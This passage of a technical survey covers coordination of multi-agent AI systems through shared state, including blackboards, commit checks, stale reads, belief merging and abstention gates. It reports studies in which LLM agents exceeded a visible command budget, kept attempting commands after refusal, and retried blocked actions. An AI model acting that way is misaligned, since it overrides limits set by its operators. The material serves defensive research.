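Agents have cooperated through a common store since the 1970s. Nii (1986), in *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*, traces the design to Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program developed between 1971 and 1976. Understanding speech takes several kinds of expertise, such as knowledge of sounds, words and grammar, and the best order for applying them depends on the sentence. Hearsay-II gave each kind its own module, called a knowledge source. The modules built up a solution piece by piece in a structured shared memory, the blackboard. A significant change to the blackboard produced an event that could trigger other modules. Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, in *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, presented the program both as a solution to speech understanding and as a general framework for coordinating independent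 processes.

The depot's rule engine works the same way. The new fact `in(C1, A)` triggers it, although nothing in the robot's program refers to the engine. However, a blackboard holds guesses that later modules may overturn, while the depot's store is meant to record the actual situation.

The design has returned with LLM agents. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) describes a system in which agents communicate only through a blackboard, which also replaces their separate memories. A language model picks which agents act next. One agent has to find contradictions by reading the messages on the blackboard, whereas a program can derive the contradiction between `in(C1, A)` and `in(C2, A)` from rule 2.

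### The world-centered architecture

In most multi-agent systems, each agent keeps its own model of its surroundings and learns from its own experience. Mantsivoda and Gavrilina argue that in a firm or a public institution these private models drift apart and the system as a whole becomes hard to check. In their "world-centered" architecture, all agents use one explicit model of the world, and each agent's own model is a part of it.

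Their six-part definition of a world, *W* = (*E*, *R*, *S*, *A*, *T*, *C*), applies to loading C1. The transition function *T*: *S* × *A* → *S* takes the state with C1 on the floor and the action `load(C1, A)`, and returns the state with C1 in van A. The store checks the constraints *C* before it commits.

The lower of the model's two layers holds the facts, the constraints and the methods for changing the facts. Agents can change a fact only by calling a method that the ontology declares. For example, a depot robot could not write `in(C1, A)` into the store directly and would have to call `load`. As with any fixed set of actions, agents can't correct a mistake unless the designers have provided a method for it.

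The upper layer holds regularities that a program learns from the facts, each with a probability. At the depot, the program might learn that a crate from a car repair shop is hazardous with probability 0.8. The regularities use the same vocabulary as the facts, and each enters the layer only if its reliability exceeds a threshold that the developers set. When the facts change, the program updates only the regularities that the change affects. All the agents then read the same facts and regularities, choose among the declared methods, and change the facts again.

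Keeping the two layers apart prevents agents from mistaking an estimate for an inspected fact, much as GURU's separate learned fields do. But if a shared regularity is wrong, every agent makes the same mistake. If inspectors open only the crates from repair shops, the store will contain few records of hazardous crates from other customers, and all the agents will underestimate the risk from those customers.

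LLM agents receive a snapshot of the current state, the declared methods as tools, and the regularities described in ordinary language. Access rules limit each agent to its own part of the model. Mantsivoda and Gavrilina add that software can generate an MCP server from a well-designed model.

They do not recommend the architecture for every domain. It is appropriate, by their definition, when six conditions hold:

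1. Somebody can state explicitly what exists in the domain.
2. Those concepts change slowly.
3. Explicit rules or protocols govern what agents do.
4. The agents can represent and share the state.
5. New kinds of things appear only within known bounds.
6. The difficulty lies in deliberating more than in perceiving.

They then rank five kinds of world by how well they meet these conditions.

| Kind of world | Examples | Suitability |
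|---|---|---|
| Institutional | Firms, governments, finance, healthcare | Ideal |
| Formal and synthetic | Games, simulated economies | High |
| Hybrid cyber-physical | Smart factories, traffic systems | Partial, as an upper layer for coordination |
| Perceptual and physical | Driving in open environments, robots in unknown spaces | Poor |
| Empty or emerging | Exploratory and creative work | None until a stable structure appears |

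The depot falls between the institutional and hybrid kinds. Its loading plan meets all six conditions, but its photograph classifier fails the last one, and the store depends on the classifier for some hazard labels.

The conditions mostly describe where a shared model is possible. They give less reason to think that agents using one would outperform agents that keep separate models and exchange messages. Mantsivoda and Gavrilina implemented the architecture in a platform, Ontobox, and report that it runs in a private clinic's management system, a car loan system and the automatic control of hydroponic farms. These deployments show that the design is feasible, but the paper contains no comparative measurements, so its claim that the architecture is the best one for institutions rests on argument. The hydroponic farms also seem closer to hybrid worlds than to the institutional ones they consider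 ideal.

Zhang (2025), in *Contextual Knowledge Sharing in Multi-Agent Long-Horizon Planning Settings*, a master's thesis at MIT, measured the value of an accurate shared state for teams of robots. Zhang added a module that combines the robots' partial views into one picture of where objects and robots are, and passes it to LLaMAR, a language-model planner for robot teams introduced in *Long-Horizon Planning for Multi-Agent Robots in Partially Observable Environments*. When Zhang gave the planner a perfect world state instead of one built from the robots' views, its success rate improved by over 16%.

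This suggests that planners benefit from a shared picture if it is accurate. A real team has no source of perfect information, so the figure is a better indication of how much perception matters than of what the module delivers. The result also fits Mantsivoda and Gavrilina's sixth condition, since the gain came from removing the perceptual problem.

### Seeing a limit and keeping to it

Some facts in a shared state are limits that apply to the whole team. Suppose van A is empty, and two robots each see 500 kg of room. One proposes to load C2 (250 kg) and the other C3 (300 kg). Each proposal is valid given what the robot saw, but together they overload the van by 50 kg. Heng (2026), in *Global Coherence*, proves more generally that agents that each check only their own spending cannot protect a budget they share. Two remedies are to have one program check the total at every commit and to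 divide the budget into separate quotas.

Heng then tested whether showing the total to LLM agents would be enough. The task came from TeamBench, a set of problems for teams with a planner, an executor that runs commands, and a verifier. The team could run 20 commands in total. Heng ran each arrangement five times with the same language model, gpt-6-sol.

| Arrangement | Runs over the limit | Commands used |
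|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 |
| Team that could see the live count | 4 of 5 | Median 29 |
| System refused the 21st command | 0 of 5 | Exactly 20 |
| Fixed quotas, 14 for the executor and 6 for the verifier | 0 of 5 | 20 at most |

The live count cut the median from 70 commands to 29, but in four of those runs the agents went past a limit while they could see the total. Heng's proof does not explain this, because it concerns agents that cannot see each other's spending. The simpler explanation is that a language model may treat a number in its context as advice, and only the refusal made the limit binding. Even after the refusal, the agents attempted between 1 and 32 further commands in each run.

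Refusal did not measurably reduce the teams' progress. Teams with refusal averaged 0.874 for partial completion, against 0.860 for ordinary teams. Teams with quotas scored 0.960, but Heng had removed another check from that arrangement, so the two remedies aren't directly comparable. Five runs per arrangement, on one task with one model, show that a visible limit can fail, but not how often it would fail elsewhere.

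An earlier round of 27 runs failed because Heng's program enforced a limit on a ledger internal to the task and did not count the 22 to 67 shell commands that the teams ran. The program made no difference to the results. The depot could make the same mistake by checking only the crates' total weight when the pallets under them also count towards the van's load.

Quotas have a drawback that did not show up in the TeamBench task. If the depot splits van A's 500 kg into 250 kg for each robot, neither can load C3, even though the van is empty. Checking the total at commit avoids this, but every loading must then go through one store.

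### When facts change before the write

The commit check protects the weight limit because the store applies it to current facts. The check doesn't cover everything an agent relied on, so a decision can still be based on a fact that changed after the agent read it, which is called a stale read.

Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (*CoAgent*, 2026) recorded one on a live Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that runs many programs at once. A faulty update had left several services running a bad software image. Agent A had to find and repair them. Agent B had to create a canary for one of them. A canary is a small test copy that later takes some of the real traffic. Agent A listed the services before the canary existed. Agent B then read the service's image, which was still bad, and copied it into the canary. Agent A repaired the services on its list. Both agents reported success, but the canary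 was still running the bad image.

If either agent had finished before the other started, the canary would have ended up with the good image. The agents also never changed the same thing, so giving each its own records to write would not have helped.

A simpler failure occurs when two agents change the same record. *S-Bus* (2026) describes agents that read the same item and each prepare a valid change, but one change then silently overwrites the other. At the depot, two robots might both read 500 kg of room in van A. One loads C1 and writes 300. The other loads C3 and writes 200. The van is full, but the store shows 200 kg of room, and the next weight check will use that figure. According to *S-Bus*, three common frameworks for LLM agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, have no rules about which agent may write to shared text.

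The usual protection is a version check. The store records which versions the agent read and commits the change only if they are still current. In the last example, the robot that loaded C3 had read version 7 of van A, but the van was at version 8 by the time the robot wrote, so the store would have rejected the change and the robot would have had to read again.

### Versions or conditions

A version check also blocks an action when the change was irrelevant to it. If a clerk adds a delivery note to van A's record, the record's version goes up and the robot has to start again. The alternative is to test the action's own conditions against the current facts, as in step 3 of the depot's procedure.

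Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, compared the version check with the check of conditions on 16 kinds of database operation, such as restarting a failed job or granting somebody access. They changed the data between the agent's read and its write, sometimes making the action unsafe. When the change was harmless, the version check still blocked 80% of the actions, and the check of conditions blocked none. Neither check allowed an unsafe write that broke a declared condition. The 80% reflects the cases they chose, since four in five of the harmless changes touched the record that the action depended on. The version check would block far fewer loadings at a depot whose clerks rarely edit van records.

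A condition check can only test what somebody has declared. Zheng and colleagues also tried five hazards that the declared conditions left out, and all five passed the condition check. The version check stopped three of them, because they altered the record that the action was about to change. It missed the other two, which were in separate tables. Suppose a mechanic reports that van A's brakes are faulty, and `load` has no condition about brakes. The version check will stop the loading if the report goes into van A's record, but neither check will stop it if the report goes into a separate maintenance table.

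For the depot, checking conditions seems the better default, because its ontology already contains the important ones. The same rule can supply both the planner's precondition and the store's check. Version checks are worth the extra interruptions where people have not yet worked out all the conditions.

If a team uses version checks, its software should record which version each agent read. When Zheng and colleagues let language models state this themselves, 4.9% of the decisions by three small models led to unsafe writes. One model, Phi-4-mini, misstated the version it had been shown in 43.7% of its proposals. Sometimes the wrong number happened to match the record's new version, so the check passed. When the software recorded the versions instead, there were no unsafe writes.

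The message an agent gets after a refusal also affects whether it tries again. Zheng and colleagues studied cases in which no repeat of the action could be safe. Agents that learned only that the version had changed, and saw a possibly outdated copy of the data, tried again in 48.2% of cases. Agents that saw the current data and learned which condition had failed tried again in 1.6%. This is a good reason for the depot's `load` tool to cite the broken rule in its error.

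A version check at commit misses an agent that only reads the shared state. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reports a test in which one agent wrote a support ticket and then rewrote it, while another read the earlier version and passed the case on. The second agent wrote nothing to the store, so the check never ran. The check would also miss a dispatcher who reads the loading plan and then telephones a customer.

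### Slow agents

Databases solved many of these problems decades ago for programs that finish in milliseconds, but an LLM agent may think for minutes between reading and writing. Lyu and colleagues tried two classical methods on ten tasks in which agents competed for the same data. With locks, an agent reserves everything it reads or writes until it finishes. The agents ended up waiting for each other in a circle 0.81 times per trial, and the team finished only 1.04 times as fast as agents working one after another. With abort and retry, an agent whose data had changed started again. This ran at 0.93 times the speed of taking turns and used 1.83 times as many tokens. Agents with no coordination passed only 13% of trials.

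CoAgent, their own system, lets agents keep working when their changes conflict and repair the results afterwards. It sets an order of precedence at the start and notifies an agent when another's change affects something it has read. The agent's language model decides whether the change matters and redoes only the steps that depended on it. CoAgent also stores a way to undo each write, so it can reverse writes made in the wrong order. Its correctness was within 5% of that achieved when agents take turns, and it ran 1.4 times as fast and used 1.15 times as many tokens.

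The correctness of the result now depends partly on the model's judgement. In 5% of trials with a cheap model, DeepSeek v4 flash, an agent misjudged whether a notification mattered. Physical events also limit what can be undone, since an agent can reverse `load` with `unload` only until the van drives off. For a hazard rule, refusing to load is safer than repairing the mistake afterwards.

### Stale reads and undone changes in one test

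Heng tested stale reads together with a failure that no check at commit can catch, in which something undoes a change after the store accepts it. The tests used τ²-bench Telecom, which simulates a telephone company's support service. A simulated customer controls the phone, and an LLM assistant controls the company's records. Heng built 12 tasks with injected changes from seven original tasks and ran them with three levels of protection. The figures count the runs that ended in a violation.

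| Injected change | No checks | Check of current conditions | Check of everything read, plus a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the planned action invalid | 14 of 34 | 0 of 35 | 0 of 34 |
| Alters a figure the assistant had read | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Undoes a change already committed | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Checking current conditions was enough when a change broke one of them, but not when it only made a figure outdated, because the write still met the conditions. The benchmark's own grader gave full marks to the assistants that passed the check with old figures, so those runs count as violations only under Heng's stricter standard, that no write should depend on an outdated fact. That standard is worth enforcing for a price the customer has just agreed to, but probably not for the time of the last call.

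The undone changes had worse effects. The assistants treated the job as done and scored 0.07 on average with the check of current conditions. The monitor kept a list of results that should still hold and sent one notice when a result disappeared. The assistant then redid the change in all 15 runs. At the depot, somebody might take C1 out of van A to reach another crate and forget to put it back. The scanner updates the store, so every fact in it is true and no rule is broken, but C1 will miss its delivery. To catch this, the store has to record that C1 *should* be in van A, as well as where it is now. The loader's commitment to the dispatcher to have C1 in the van by ten is such a record.

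Heng's panel does not show how often these failures happen in ordinary use, because the experiment caused every one of them. It used one language model and only two tasks for stale reads and three for undone changes. It also left out harmless changes, the cases where version checks blocked most of the valid actions in Zheng and colleagues' results.

### What an agent has to see when the rules change

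Showing every agent the whole shared state uses up a language model's limited context and may expose information that some agents should not have. The alternative is to give each agent only the fields its decisions depend on, but a rule change can alter which fields those are.

Suppose the depot has only weight limits, and the program that approves loadings receives each crate's weight and each van's remaining room. The depot then adopts the hazard rule. Van A could hold a 200 kg crate of either food or ordinary goods. The program receives the same data in both cases, including 300 kg of remaining room, but C2 can be loaded only with the ordinary goods. The program therefore also needs each van's contents and each crate's label.

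Heng turned this into a procedure. A program searches for two situations that have the same values in the chosen fields but permit different actions. If it finds a pair, it adds the smallest field that tells them apart and searches again. When no such pair remains, it drops any field it can do without. In a simulation without LLM agents, Heng applied the procedure to 200 projects that shared a purchasing budget. Their rules changed two or three times, for example to require special approval for hazardous materials. The procedure chose from about twelve fields, each assigned a size to represent the space it would take up in an agent's context.

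| Fields available to the checking program | Cost, relative to all fields | Invalid purchases accepted | Valid purchases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fields | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Original fields, old rules kept | 19.5% | 3,961 | 0 |
| Original fields, new rules applied | 19.5% | 0 | 2,618 |
| Fields chosen again after each rule change | 28.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Fields chosen again, but values not read again | 28.0% | 5,244 | 5,580 |

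The procedure's zeros were guaranteed, because the simulated projects were small enough for a program to examine every possible situation. Its cost is more informative. Before any rule appeared that the fields could not express, the procedure chose 3.5 fields on average, at a cost about 11% above the minimum possible. Heng did not test whether agents make better proposals when they see only the chosen fields.

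As the last two rows show, none of the 7,800 changes of value in the simulation required a new selection of fields, but each of the 450 changes of rule did. A version check handles changes of value, but it does not detect when a new rule depends on a field that nobody was watching, so a depot that edits its ontology also has to review which fields each agent sees.

In 50 of the projects, the last rule change introduced a purchasing freeze that none of the fields recorded. The procedure reported each of these cases as unresolved and approved nothing that the freeze might forbid. If a new depot regulation depended on the temperature inside each crate, no selection from the existing records would be enough, and somebody would have to start measuring that temperature.

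## How conflicting beliefs are merged

A store that checks every change against current facts can still receive two reports that cannot both be true. Suppose a clerk records crate C3 as ordinary because the delivery note lists it that way. An inspector then opens it, finds chemicals and reports it as hazardous. The planner needs a single classification before it can load the vans.

### What a reasoner can detect

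A reasoner finds this conflict because rule 1 forbids a crate from belonging to two of the three subclasses. It can find only conflicts that a rule forbids. The depot's ontology doesn't limit a crate to one weight or to one van at a time, so a store that lists C3 at both 300 kg and 350 kg is consistent.

In OWL, a designer can close the first gap by declaring `weight` functional, so that each crate has at most one weight. But if the designer also declares `in` functional, a reasoner given `in(C1, A)` and `in(C1, B)` will infer that A and B are two names for one van. It will report a contradiction only if somebody has also stated that A and B are different vans.

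A conflict is useful because it shows that at least one report is wrong. But a false report that breaks no rule goes unnoticed, as the clerk's entry would have if the inspector had never opened C3.

The store can't simply keep both reports as plain facts, though. An entailment fails only where the facts could be true and the conclusion false. Contradictory facts can never all be true, so they entail everything. The same result follows step by step:

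1. C3 is hazardous (the inspector's report).
2. So C3 is hazardous or van B can carry 5,000 kg, because an "or" statement is true when one half of it is.
3. C3 is not hazardous (the clerk's entry and rule 1).
4. So van B can carry 5,000 kg.

The same steps would prove that van B can carry nothing. In practice, most OWL reasoners report the inconsistency and stop answering queries, so a dispute about one crate can delay the loading of all the others.

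In the 1970s the logician Nuel Belnap proposed a logic for computers that take in information from several sources. A statement in it can be true, false, both (some sources affirm it and others deny it) or neither (no source mentions it), and a contradiction about one statement doesn't imply every other statement. OWL uses classical logic, where it does, so a team using OWL has to record who reported each claim rather than the claim itself. "The clerk reported that C3 is ordinary" and "the inspector reported that C3 is hazardous" can both be true.

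### A belief stored as somebody's belief

A vocabulary for such records exists. Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, wrote an OWL ontology of 22 classes based on a theory that the philosopher Michael Bratman developed in the 1980s. The theory explains what agents do by what they believe, what they want and what they have committed themselves to doing. In the ontology's terms, with the justifications shortened to text, the two reports become:

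```
belief_41  type           Belief
belief_41  isBeliefOf     clerk
belief_41  refersTo       state_C3_ordinary
belief_41  hasValidity    from 08:05
belief_41  isJustifiedBy  "delivery note lists C3 as ordinary"

belief_42  type           Belief
belief_42  isBeliefOf     inspector
belief_42  refersTo       state_C3_hazardous
belief_42  hasValidity    from 09:12
belief_42  isJustifiedBy  "opened C3 and found chemicals"
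```

The validity interval lets somebody look up later what the clerk believed at nine o'clock. The ontology also links each belief to the process that generated it and to the desires and intentions it led to. In an example by Zuppiroli and colleagues, a banking app notifies an agent that somebody has requested $250. The notification triggers a process that generates a belief, which motivates a desire to pay, and the desire leads to an intention.

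A belief here refers to a "world state". Zuppiroli and colleagues describe this in one place as the environment as an agent perceives it, and in another as a situation that holds regardless of agents. Only the first description suits a store of conflicting beliefs, because at most one of the two states above is real. Each state also needs content that a program can compare. In the payment example the content is an English comment, and a reasoner can't detect a conflict between two comments. The depot could use its own vocabulary to write each state's facts in a separate named graph, a labelled set of triples that the reasoner doesn't combine with the others.

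Zuppiroli and colleagues also put the ontology into GPT-4o's prompt and tested whether the model noticed contradictions in everyday tasks. In two of nine tests, it caught inconsistencies that it missed without the ontology, and it did equally well either way in the other seven. One of the supposed inconsistencies was buying water filters while at work, which people can do online. The researchers call the test a proof of feasibility.

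After recording the sources, the depot still has two conflicting beliefs about C3 and has not decided between them. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists this as one of the ways shared memories fail, because an agent that reads both records has no principled way to choose between them. It also lists the loss of a fact's source, after which the system can show that the fact is present but not how it got there. Most merging rules use the sources.

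### The newest report and the majority

The simplest merge rule keeps whichever belief arrived last. Software often applies this rule without anyone choosing it. *S-Bus* reports a test in which four agents wrote to one shared record at the same time. In each of the 20 trials, some writes disappeared without notice.

Letting the newest report override earlier ones is sensible for crate locations, because crates move, but not for the contents of C3, which stay the same. *Logic Based Merging* (Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2011), a review of logical methods for combining beliefs, reports an argument by Delgrande, Dubois and Lang that when successive reports concern something that has not changed, the last one is not more likely to be right just because it came last. When some sources are more reliable than others, the system should give them explicit weights instead of relying on the order in which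 reports arrive.

*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a program that scores each claim by factors including its age and its source's track record. The higher-scoring claim wins only if the margin reaches a set threshold. Otherwise, the program marks the conflict as unresolved. Each source has a separate track record for each subject, so an inspector's accuracy at identifying chemicals does not raise the score of their weight estimates. Track records drift back towards neutral over time.

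Condorcet's jury theorem supports majority voting. If a group faces a yes-or-no question, each member is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is wrong falls towards zero as the group grows. Three such agents, each right 70% of the time, would produce a correct majority 78% of the time. Konieczny and Pino Pérez point out that these conditions are restrictive, since the question must be binary and nobody may be undecided. For members who are unsure, they cite a later result that supports letting each member name every answer it thinks possible and choosing the answer named most often.

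Independence is the harder condition for a team of programs to meet. Three language models that read the same delivery note will probably all repeat any mistake in it, and when that happens their three votes provide little more evidence than one.

Votes on separate facts can also add up to a record that no voter would accept. Suppose three agents disagree about van A, though all agree that C1 is food:

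| | C1 in van A | C2 in van A | C2 hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher | yes | yes | no |
| Loader | yes | no | yes |
| Inspector | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Each agent's account obeys rule 2. The majority's account has food and hazardous goods in one van.

### Merging under constraints

Belief merging treats the situation as a whole. In the first family of methods that Konieczny and Pino Pérez present, a program lists every situation that satisfies the constraints and measures how far each is from what each source reported, usually by counting the statements on which the two differ. It then adds up the distances for each situation and keeps the situation or situations with the lowest total.

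In the table above, the majority's account differs from each agent's by one statement, for a total of 3, but rule 2 excludes it. Each agent's own account differs from the other two by two statements each, for a total of 4. The remaining four situations score 5 or 6. The three agents' accounts therefore tie, and the merged result is that one of the agents is right about everything, without identifying which one.

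Konieczny and Pino Pérez set out conditions for a reasonable merge. The result must satisfy the constraints. If all the sources and the constraints can be true together, the merge must combine them. The result must not depend on how a source words its beliefs, and a merge of two sources must not favour either one.

A team has to choose carefully which rules constrain a merge. A rule such as "a crate is in at most one van" describes what is physically possible, so a merge can safely discard accounts that break it. Rule 2 is a regulation, which people can break. In the example, the account closest to the three reports has chemicals loaded next to food, and a merge constrained by rule 2 would discard it. The depot should merge under the physical rules only, then check the result against rule 2.

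Adding up the distances is one way to combine them. Konieczny and Pino Pérez illustrate another with an example in which the owners of a block of flats are deciding whether to build a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park. Building two or more raises the rent. Owners 1 and 2 want all three and don't mind the higher rent. Owner 3 wants nothing built and no increase. Owner 4 wants the tennis court and the car park but no increase, which is impossible.

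| Decision | Distance from owners 1 and 2 | Owner 3 | Owner 4 | Total | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build all three, rent rises | 0 each | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Build only the tennis court | 2 each | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Build only the car park | 2 each | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 |

Choosing the lowest total favours building everything. Arbitration, which gives priority to the least satisfied owner, favours building only the tennis court or only the car park.

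Arbitration is attractive when the owners are merging wishes, but it is less clear that a compromise between beliefs has any value, because the truth need not lie between the reports. Konieczny and Pino Pérez give the example of doctors who propose different treatments for a patient, where choosing one treatment is better than mixing them. They distinguish merging that aims to represent a group fairly from merging that aims to find the truth. The depot needs the first kind for customers' preferred delivery times and the second for hazard labels.

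These merging rules assume that all sources are equally reliable. Weights remove that assumption, but they need a common scale, so that 0.8 from the classifier means the same as 0.8 from a partner firm's system. That may hold for identical sensors, but Konieczny and Pino Pérez consider it unrealistic for many other sources. They also note that merging rules are rarely immune to manipulation, where a source that can predict the outcome misreports its beliefs to influence it.

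### Keeping the reasons for each belief

A merge produces an answer but not a way to withdraw it when one of the reports behind it collapses. Truth maintenance addresses this. Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving*, described a program that attaches a justification to each fact and decides from the justifications which facts to believe. At the depot the clerk's entry might support a chain:

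```
ordinary(C3)            because  the delivery note lists C3 as ordinary
may_travel(C3, C1)      because  ordinary(C3), food(C1)
planned: load(C3, A)    because  may_travel(C3, C1), room(A) ≥ 300
```

If the note turns out to belong to another crate, the program withdraws the three lines that depended on it and keeps `food(C1)`. If somebody had also opened C3 and found ordinary goods, the first line would have a second justification, and the program would keep all three.

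Doyle also allowed a belief to rest on the *lack* of another belief. The depot could treat a crate as harmless because nobody believes it is hazardous. A planner also assumes that every missing fact is false, but Doyle's program records the assumption and withdraws it, along with every belief that depends on it, as soon as a hazard report arrives.

When a contradiction appears, the program traces the recorded dependencies back to the assumptions responsible, instead of undoing recent steps in order. This narrows the search for the mistake to the delivery note and the inspection, but doesn't show which is wrong. A design Johan de Kleer published in 1986 can continue with both possibilities, and labels each belief with the assumptions it needs.

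Developers have recently brought this idea to the memories of LLM agents. In *PACMI* (2026), the memories are in ordinary language, so a language model has to work out which old ones new evidence affects. *PACMI* grades how valid each memory still is, so that an agent can rank them. It never deletes a memory, because a superseded one is still the right answer to a question about the past, such as why the loader thought C3 was safe.

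*Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) tested agents that record what each verdict depends on when they reach it. They were nearly as safe as agents that rechecked everything, and made 37% fewer verification calls in the main setting. The method works only as far as the agent records its reasons, and a language model's account of its reasons may be wrong. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) therefore checks the account by experiment. It removes the withdrawn evidence, reruns the same program on what is left, and keeps the item if the program still produces it. This takes another run of the program, but it tests whether the item actually depends on the withdrawn evidence. Asking a second model whether the evidence supports the item would not test that.

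### Acting only when every completion agrees

The remaining option is to leave a conflict unresolved and decide whether it matters. *LatticeMind* (2026) points out that majority votes, debates between models and model judges don't allow this, because they merge answers without keeping a lasting record of which items are in dispute.

Shan and colleagues, whose vocabulary experiment tested how consistently a model fills in a record, also designed a protocol for this case. It works in four steps:

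1. Several agents read the same evidence and fill in the same record. In each field an agent can write a definite value, Unknown if the evidence is silent, or Conflicting if it points in different directions.
2. One designated program merges the records by a fixed rule. No other agent may write the result to the shared state.
3. A program called the gate lists every completion of the merged record, which means every way of replacing each Unknown or Conflicting field with a definite value from its vocabulary.
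4. The gate applies a written policy to each completion. If they all lead to the same action, it authorises that action. Otherwise it abstains.

Suppose nobody has recorded whether C3 is hazardous, and the policy is to load all three crates if the rules allow it and otherwise hold the vans.

| Completion | Loadings the rules allow | Action |
|---|---|---|
| C3 is not hazardous | C1 and C3 in van A, C2 in van B | Load |
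| C3 is hazardous | None | Hold |

The two completions lead to different actions, so the gate abstains. A planner with the closed-world default considers only the first row. Suppose an inspector then establishes that C3 is harmless, but not whether it is food or ordinary goods. One field is still unknown, but both completions allow the same loading, so the gate authorises it. Only an unknown that changes the action can block it, so the gate also identifies what somebody should check.

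If the true state is among the completions, any authorised action is the right one, because the policy gives that action for every completion. Shan and colleagues state that this guarantee requires a policy that always gives the same action for the same state, a full list of possible values, correct definite values, and software that nobody has tampered with.

The gate can abstain even when one loading obeys every rule in all completions. Suppose C3 is recorded as ordinary and only C2's label is missing. Putting C1 and C3 in van A and C2 in van B is safe either way. But if the policy also favours spare room in van A, it will load C1 with C2 whenever C2 is harmless. The completions then give different actions, so the gate abstains. A depot could avoid this by having the policy return all permitted loadings for each completion and authorising any loading that every completion permits.

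Completions also multiply. Ten crates with missing hazard labels have 1,024 completions, and the planner or optimiser would have to solve each one.

### Why keeping more open never authorises more

Merging rules differ in how many completions they leave. Shan and colleagues prove that if one rule always leaves at least the completions that another leaves, it never authorises an action that the other would not.

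Let *F* be the completions left by the rule that keeps fewer, and *M* those left by the rule that keeps more, so that *F* lies inside *M*. If the gate authorises action *a* after the second rule, then the policy gives *a* for every completion in *M*, and therefore for every completion in *F*. Since *F* is not empty, the gate also authorises *a* after the first rule.

The proof works only if one set of completions contains the other. A rule that leaves ten completions is not necessarily stricter than one that leaves two, because the two may not be among the ten.

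A designer can compare merging rules before running them by checking which completions each rule leaves. Suppose a rule writes Conflicting in every field where the agents disagree. Such a field can take any value, so the rule leaves every completion that a majority vote or the newest report would leave. It therefore never authorises more actions than either of those rules, and never more correct ones.

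### Two tests of the gate

The first test, which Shan and colleagues call E2, had 48 synthetic cases with missing or conflicting information. In half of them, this changed the right action, so the system should have abstained. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two halves. A system that used the closed-world assumption scored 0.500 because it answered every case. A system that recorded Unknown and Conflicting but had no gate also scored 0.500. With the gate, the score was 1.000.

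The perfect score means little because the benchmark measures conformity to the policy the gate executes. The second 0.500 is more informative because it shows that marking a field as unknown gives no protection unless a program acts on the mark.

Shan and colleagues also tested 72 unauthorised writes by agents. The system blocked all 72 when it enforced its rule about who may write what, and none when it did not.

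The other test, E3, used 36 cases about software vulnerabilities, most of them synthetic variants of published advisories. Three agents, running on the models Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi, had each filled in a five-field record for every case. Shan and colleagues replayed the same records through different merging rules, so only the rule varied. The policy gave a definite action in 24 cases, and the system should have abstained in the other 12. A false authorisation is an action in one of those 12. Coverage is the share of the 24 in which the system took any action.

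| Merging rule | False authorisations (of 12) | Coverage (of 24) | Correct actions and abstentions (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use one agent's record | 3 | 0.792 | 0.750 |
| Newest record wins | 2 to 4 | 0.792 to 0.917 | 0.750 to 0.806 |
| A lone definite value beats Unknown | 6 | 0.875 | 0.722 |
| Majority vote in each field | 1 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Keep every disagreement | 0 | 0.708 | 0.806 |

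The majority vote's false authorisation came from a field recording whether attackers were known to be exploiting a flaw. Two agents wrote Confirmed and the third wrote Unknown. The vote treated Unknown as a losing answer, so the record looked complete and the gate authorised an immediate patch. When the merge wrote Conflicting instead, the possible completions of the record led to three different actions, and the gate abstained.

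The two rules differ in safety by only that one case, which is not a statistically significant difference (p = 1.0). The vote also gave an answer in three more cases, but that difference is not significant either (p ≈ 0.25).

The majority vote acted in four cases where the other rule abstained, and the accuracy totals imply that two of those actions were right and two were wrong. One wrong action was the false authorisation. The other was among the 24 cases with a definite answer, so the false-authorisation count doesn't include it. Four cases are too few to establish a rate, but they give no reason to think the extra actions were reliable. If a wrong action puts chemicals next to food and an abstention takes ten minutes of an inspector's time, the depot should keep its disagreements rather than settle them by vote. A majority vote is good enough where wrong actions and abstentions both do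 little harm.

With the newest-record rule, the outcome depended on which agent finished last. Seven of the 12 cases ended in a false authorisation under at least one of the six possible orders, and none did under all six. The rule that lets a single definite value override Unknown gives the same result in any order, but it produced the most false authorisations. At the depot, it would record C3 as harmless if one agent reported it as harmless and the other two reported Unknown.

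None of these rules protects against a confident false report. In 36 separate cases that tested how the system reads evidence, it recognised every gap and 92% of conflicts, but recorded the right value in only 83% of the fields where the evidence was clear. None of those errors led to an unsafe answer in these cases, but the gate cannot catch them because it treats every definite value as correct.

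The agents in E3 also read the same evidence with the same instructions, so they were likely to share mistakes. If the delivery note for C3 is wrong and all three agents rely on it, they will agree that the crate is ordinary. The merge then has no disagreement to keep, the record has one completion, and the gate authorises loading the chemicals with the food. Shan and colleagues conclude that a team still needs a separate check for errors that all its agents share. For C3, that check needs evidence other than the delivery note, such as an inspector opening the crate.

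## How agents with different vocabularies come to understand each other

The agents that filled in a record about C3 could all be wrong about the crate, but they agreed on what "hazardous" meant. A haulage firm that starts sharing deliveries with the depot may mean something else by it. The firm has its own ontology, written by its own staff for its own trucks and customers:

```
Depot                       Partner
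Crate                       Package
  FoodCrate                   Perishable
  HazardousCrate              DangerousGoods
  OrdinaryCrate               GeneralFreight
                                Aerosol
weight(crate, kg)           grossWeight(package, lb)
in(crate, van)              loadedOn(package, truck)
```

Before their programs can exchange facts, the two firms need a mapping, which is a set of correspondences between the terms of their ontologies. Each correspondence names one term from each ontology and the relation between them. `HazardousCrate` may mean the same as `DangerousGoods`, one may be narrower than the other, or they may only overlap. A correspondence between quantities also needs a conversion, such as multiplying the partner's pounds by 0.4536 to get kilograms.

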